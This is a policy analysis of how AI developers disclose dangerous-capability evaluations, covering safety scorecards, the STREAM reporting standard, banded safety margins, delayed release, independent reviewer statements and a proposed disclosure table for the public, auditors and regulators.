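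The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses expert reviewers to grade nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

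### Why a disclosure score is not a safety score

How much a company discloses does not show how dangerous its models are. Cohere scored 8% in the SaferAI study and Anthropic scored 34%, but Anthropic's models are much more capable, so Cohere's low score does not mean that its models are more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues also credit a company for having a threshold without judging whether it is strict enough, so a developer could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

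The safety index has a wider scope and grades different areas separately. The best grade for information sharing was a B+, but the best for existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most extreme risks, was a D+. The information-sharing grade is therefore a better guide to disclosure than the overall grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

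The choice of evidence can change how developers rank. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which covers only the text of the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also covers areas such as safety research. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong. To track a developer's disclosure over time, readers should use one index whose criteria have stayed the same and check which individual answers changed.

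### STREAM and its treatment of sensitive details

STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues applied, shows how a developer can report a dangerous test without publishing all of it. McCaslin and colleagues designed it with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Most have a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a full point.

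To get full credit on thresholds, a developer must state which scores would suggest that the model has a dangerous ability, which would suggest that it does not, and whether it chose these ranges before the test. In one worked example, novices score 60% on a laboratory test, and a hypothetical developer publishes that score as its cut-off, along with what it means. A model that scores below 60% has probably not reached the level of concern. A higher score calls for more testing because it does not by itself show that the model has reached that level. The developer registered this rule with an outside organisation before the test.

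STREAM asks for one example question from each test, with dangerous parts removed. An example in the standard has the name of a virus and the genes to modify redacted, but keeps the instruction to write a step-by-step protocol and a note that the question is of about average difficulty. Readers can tell that the test requires planning as well as factual knowledge. Anthropic described a private 33-question test for Claude Opus 4 as covering biological weapons and steps in making them. Reed and colleagues could not tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan. Publishing one example would do little to contaminate future models' training data.

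If a detail is too sensitive to publish even in redacted form, the developer can give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the public report. For example, a developer might withhold the prompts it used to get past a model's safeguards and have an institute confirm that the prompts were good enough. STREAM gives developers the same credit for this as for publishing the detail.

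A weakness of this arrangement is that the developer decides what is sensitive and may choose who confirms it. STREAM also measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get a high score by fully describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

### Margins in bands and delayed release

No leading developer appears to report its safety margin in bands. The nearest precedents are OpenAI's old risk scale (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and the AILuminate benchmark's five grades for safety results, but neither describes a margin.

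Bands keep the cut-off secret only if the developer also withholds the scores. In the earlier example, the three models scored 22%, 31% and 44%, and with a fixed cut-off their margins fell into the bands "more than 20", "10 to 20" and "less than 10" points. Readers can infer from the first announcement that the cut-off is above 42%, from the second that it is between 41% and 51%, and from the third that it is between 44% and 54%. If the cut-off has stayed the same, it must be between 44% and 51%. A developer that already publishes its scores would therefore reveal little more by publishing the cut-off too.

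Delayed release works better when information is sensitive only for a while. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Computer-security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI developer could publish the cut-off and score for each model when it releases the next one, and use a cryptographic commitment to show that it had not altered them.

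Figures published late can still reveal a trend. In the same example, the public would already know the first two margins, 28 and 19 points, when the third model came out. Another 9-point fall would leave a margin of 10, so readers would expect a close result before they learned that the true margin was 6. However, delayed figures don't help someone who wants to contest the release itself. Delay also works better for cut-offs and scores than for dangerous test items, which may still be dangerous years later.

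### Reviewers' statements and separate versions

A summary is more useful if an outsider who has seen the full evidence adds a statement. METR did this when it judged whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. SecureBio has published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5, which gives readers a second account independent of the developer's.

The reviewer's statement should be specific. If it reads only "We reviewed the evaluation and found it reasonable," readers have to guess what the reviewer checked. A better statement would confirm that the developer fixed the cut-off before the final test, used the same cut-off for the previous model, and reported every test it had planned. A reviewer can do this in three sentences without revealing the cut-off or any test items.

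Developers can also write separate versions of a document for different readers. EU rules already require them to do this for the AI Office and the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into what everyone may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what should stay private. As a precaution, it widens access only when there is high confidence about the effects of sharing.

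This is a reasonable way to handle biological detail. But the private tier should not include anything that a safety verdict depends on, because then nobody outside the company could check that part of the verdict. An independent reviewer who has seen the full version should also confirm that the public version is not misleading. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out a test that the model nearly failed.

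### A proposal for the five items

The table lists the information proposed for each audience to judge whether a developer is making progress. Most developers now disclose less than this. The public would get enough to follow trends and ask good questions, the auditor enough to check the developer's work, and the regulator enough to compare companies and act before a release.

| Item | Public | Auditor | Regulator | Strongest objection to disclosure |
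|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Subject, number of items, one redacted example | Every item, and every change since the last model | A sample, with the right to see the rest | Items can teach attackers, and later models may train on them |
| Scoring method | Attempts, time, tools, and whether safeguards were on | Prompts, code and full transcripts | The auditor's findings, with details on request | Good elicitation methods can help attackers and rivals |
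| Cut-off | The number and the date of any change | The number, its history and the reasons for it | The same, from every developer | Companies may loosen their cut-offs to match a rival's |
| Result | The overall score and its uncertainty | Every run, including discarded ones | The full result before release | A high score can advertise a model to attackers |
| Decision rule | Who decides, on what evidence, and what follows | Records of the decision and any dissent | The rule and every exception to it | A rigid rule can punish an honest change of mind |

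The developer would have to justify any departure from the table for each item it wanted to withhold. It could cite the danger of releasing a test question, but it would need a separate reason to withhold the cut-off for the same test, and "this concerns biological weapons" would not be enough. It could then publish a range, or release the exact number later, and have an auditor confirm that the cut-off had not changed.

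A company that has never set a cut-off should say so publicly and describe the evidence that would change its mind. Reed and colleagues recommend this even for companies that rely on expert judgment. A company could list the results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, without promising to treat them as decisive. For example, it might say that a score above the expert average on two of three biology tests would normally lead to a longer trial. If a model then scored that high and the company skipped the trial, readers could ask why.

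Experts disagree about how firm such commitments should be. Stelling and colleagues mark companies down for discretionary wording because outsiders can't predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. But they acknowledge that a framework can also help a company learn, and that flexibility is useful for that. They don't say whether accountability or learning should come first. The choice matters a great deal for cut-offs, since a company that is still learning will want to change them often.

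Guidance also differs on what to do when the effects of disclosure are unclear. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, uncertainty is a reason to keep information within a smaller group. Under STREAM, developers should publish unless they have a reason not to, and should show an outsider what they hold back. The Forum's approach makes more sense for a laboratory protocol, because nobody can withdraw it once it is public. With a cut-off, the greater danger is usually that a company sets it badly and nobody outside finds out.
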